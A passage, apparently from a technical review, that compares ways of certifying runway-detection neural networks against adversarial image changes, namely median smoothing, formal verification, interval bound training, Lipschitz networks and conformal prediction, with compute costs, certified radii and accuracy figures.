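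With a diffusion denoiser, even the ground test would need a lot of compute. At the 1.5 seconds per image that Carlini and colleagues measured, the test set would take about 43,000 GPU-hours, even with every frame reduced to 256×256 pixels.

A smaller test would be nearly as informative, because extra frames from the same airport add little. Certifying 1,000 frames, spread over the roughly 490 test runways, takes 15 hours on one T4. The ten-copy detector needs a larger ground sample, because bounding a 99.3rd percentile with 99.999% confidence requires at least about 1,700 copies, and a tight bound requires many more. With 10,000 copies per frame, 1,000 frames take 76 hours. Developers could repeat a test of that size after each retraining.

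### Other methods tried on runway images

Formal verification gives a definite answer about the base detector. Noémie Cohen (not Jeremy Cohen of the smoothing theorem), Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) describe an early version of VerifIoU in *Verification for Object Detection*. Their small network takes a 256×256 image and returns a single box, so there are no duplicates to remove. For changes of up to 0.0004 to every pixel value, a tenth of a grey level, they proved an IoU of at least 0.5 on 97% of the frames. At 0.0008 the share fell to 28%. They also made a comparison with an earlier verification of a network that finds the runway's corners, the next stage in a landing system. That network tolerated changes of only 0.00000001 on all its test images, so a certified box would not have been enough to certify the whole system.

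Interval bound propagation is a simpler kind of formal verification. It replaces each pixel value with a range and calculates the resulting range after every layer. This takes roughly as much arithmetic as two ordinary passes, so an aircraft could do it in flight. But the ranges widen from layer to layer, and with the network just described, plain intervals certified no boxes. The remedy is to train the network to keep the ranges narrow, as Nirala and Sarkar did with their runway detector, a modified YOLOv2. The review by Lébé and colleagues gives no figures for how many crops Nirala and Sarkar certified.

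Lébé and colleagues' method, which limits how much the layers can amplify a change, also needs only one pass, and the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one. Their results were modest for LipSSD but much better for a second detector, LipFCOS. With changes of norm 1.0 to LARD frames, LipFCOS kept an AP of 82.4% under the vanishing attack and 37.4% under the attack on box positions, compared with 5.2% and 2.2% for the ordinary version. On clean frames, LipFCOS had an AP of 88.8%, compared with 96.5% for the ordinary version. A better attack could lower the AP figures measured under attack.

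Conformal prediction, which enlarges each box by a margin calculated from labelled calibration frames, covers ordinary errors but not attacks. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* applies it to YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 detectors at 640×640. With a permitted error rate of 30%, the enlarged boxes enclosed the whole runway on 74–77% of test frames, with an average margin of 7 to 12 pixels per side. When only boxes that enclose the whole runway counted as correct, the enlargement raised AP from about 1% to 53–57%. The guarantee is an average over frames like the calibration ones, and a wider margin can't help if an attack removes the box.

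| Method | Images | Changes covered | Result | Kind of guarantee | Passes in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification by Cohen and colleagues | LARD, 256×256 | ℓ∞ up to 0.0004 or 0.0008 | IoU of at least 0.5 on 97% or 28% of frames | Certain, for each tested frame | 1 |
| Interval-bound training by Nirala and Sarkar | LARD crops, 128×128 | ℓ∞ | No figure in the review | Certain, for each tested frame | 1, or about 3 with a live certificate |
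| LipSSD and LipFCOS | LARD 2.0, 1024×1024 | ℓ2 of 1.0, known attacks only | AP under attack of 20–48% and 37–88% | None | 1 |
| Conformal prediction | LARD, 640×640 | None | Whole runway enclosed on 74–77% of frames | Average over similar frames | 1 |
| Median smoothing | Everyday photographs (COCO) | ℓ2 up to 0.36 | Certified AP of 4.2% | Very likely, for each certified frame | 2,000, or about 10 without a live certificate |

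The results in the table can't be ranked because they measure different things on different images. Smoothing is also the only method in the table without a result on runways.

### Where smoothing does better and worse

The main advantage of smoothing is that it works with any detector, even without retraining. Lébé and colleagues avoided YOLO and transformer detectors because some of their layers are hard to constrain, and they had to train their networks from scratch. Formal verification is more limited still. Liu and colleagues write that existing tools for detectors handle two or three convolutional layers and as many linear ones, and that bound propagation for a YOLO at 640×640 may need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory. (That presumably refers to the tighter methods, since plain intervals need only about twice the memory of an ordinary pass.)

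The radius is also competitive on small images. Changing every value of a 256×256 colour image by 0.0008 gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.35, so a smoothing certificate with ε = 0.36 covers every such change. Formal verification succeeded on 28% of the frames at this level. Nobody has measured how many of those frames smoothing would certify, and its noise might hide the smallest runways, whose boxes cover only 70 pixels. Formal verification does better when the form of the change is known. Cohen and colleagues proved an IoU of at least 0.5 on 67% of frames when the whole image became up to 0.008 brighter, a change with a norm of 3.5.

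Unlike a formal proof, smoothing has a small chance of giving a false certificate, but this is a minor drawback because lowering that chance takes few extra copies. The main disadvantage is the number of passes, although critics can overstate it. Liu and colleagues calculate that smoothing would need 3.9 billion samples to certify a radius of 2/255, but they assume a noise level of a sixth of that radius. At ε/σ = 1.44 and the same confidence of 98%, the minimum is 51 samples. Their example is still subject to the limit on per-pixel changes, because allowing a change of 2/255 at every value of a 640×640 image would require a σ of about 6.

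### A margin for errors and attacks together

Conformal prediction can be combined with smoothing so that nearly all the computation happens on the ground. For each labelled calibration frame, the developers would use the smoothing bounds to find the smallest box that an attack could produce, then measure how far the true runway extends beyond it. Conformal prediction turns these distances into a single margin, which the aircraft adds to every box. The enlarged box contains the whole runway at the chosen rate on new frames like the calibration ones, even after any attack within the certified radius.

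With ten copies in flight, only the four limits on inward movement matter, so random noise adds at most 4 percentage points to the error rate. In the 40-by-20-pixel example, protection against attacks would add about 5 pixels per side to the margin for ordinary errors. The guarantee would still be an average over frames and would still require varied and representative airports. Researchers have built attack-resistant versions of conformal prediction using Lipschitz networks, but this combination with smoothing seems to be untested on runways.
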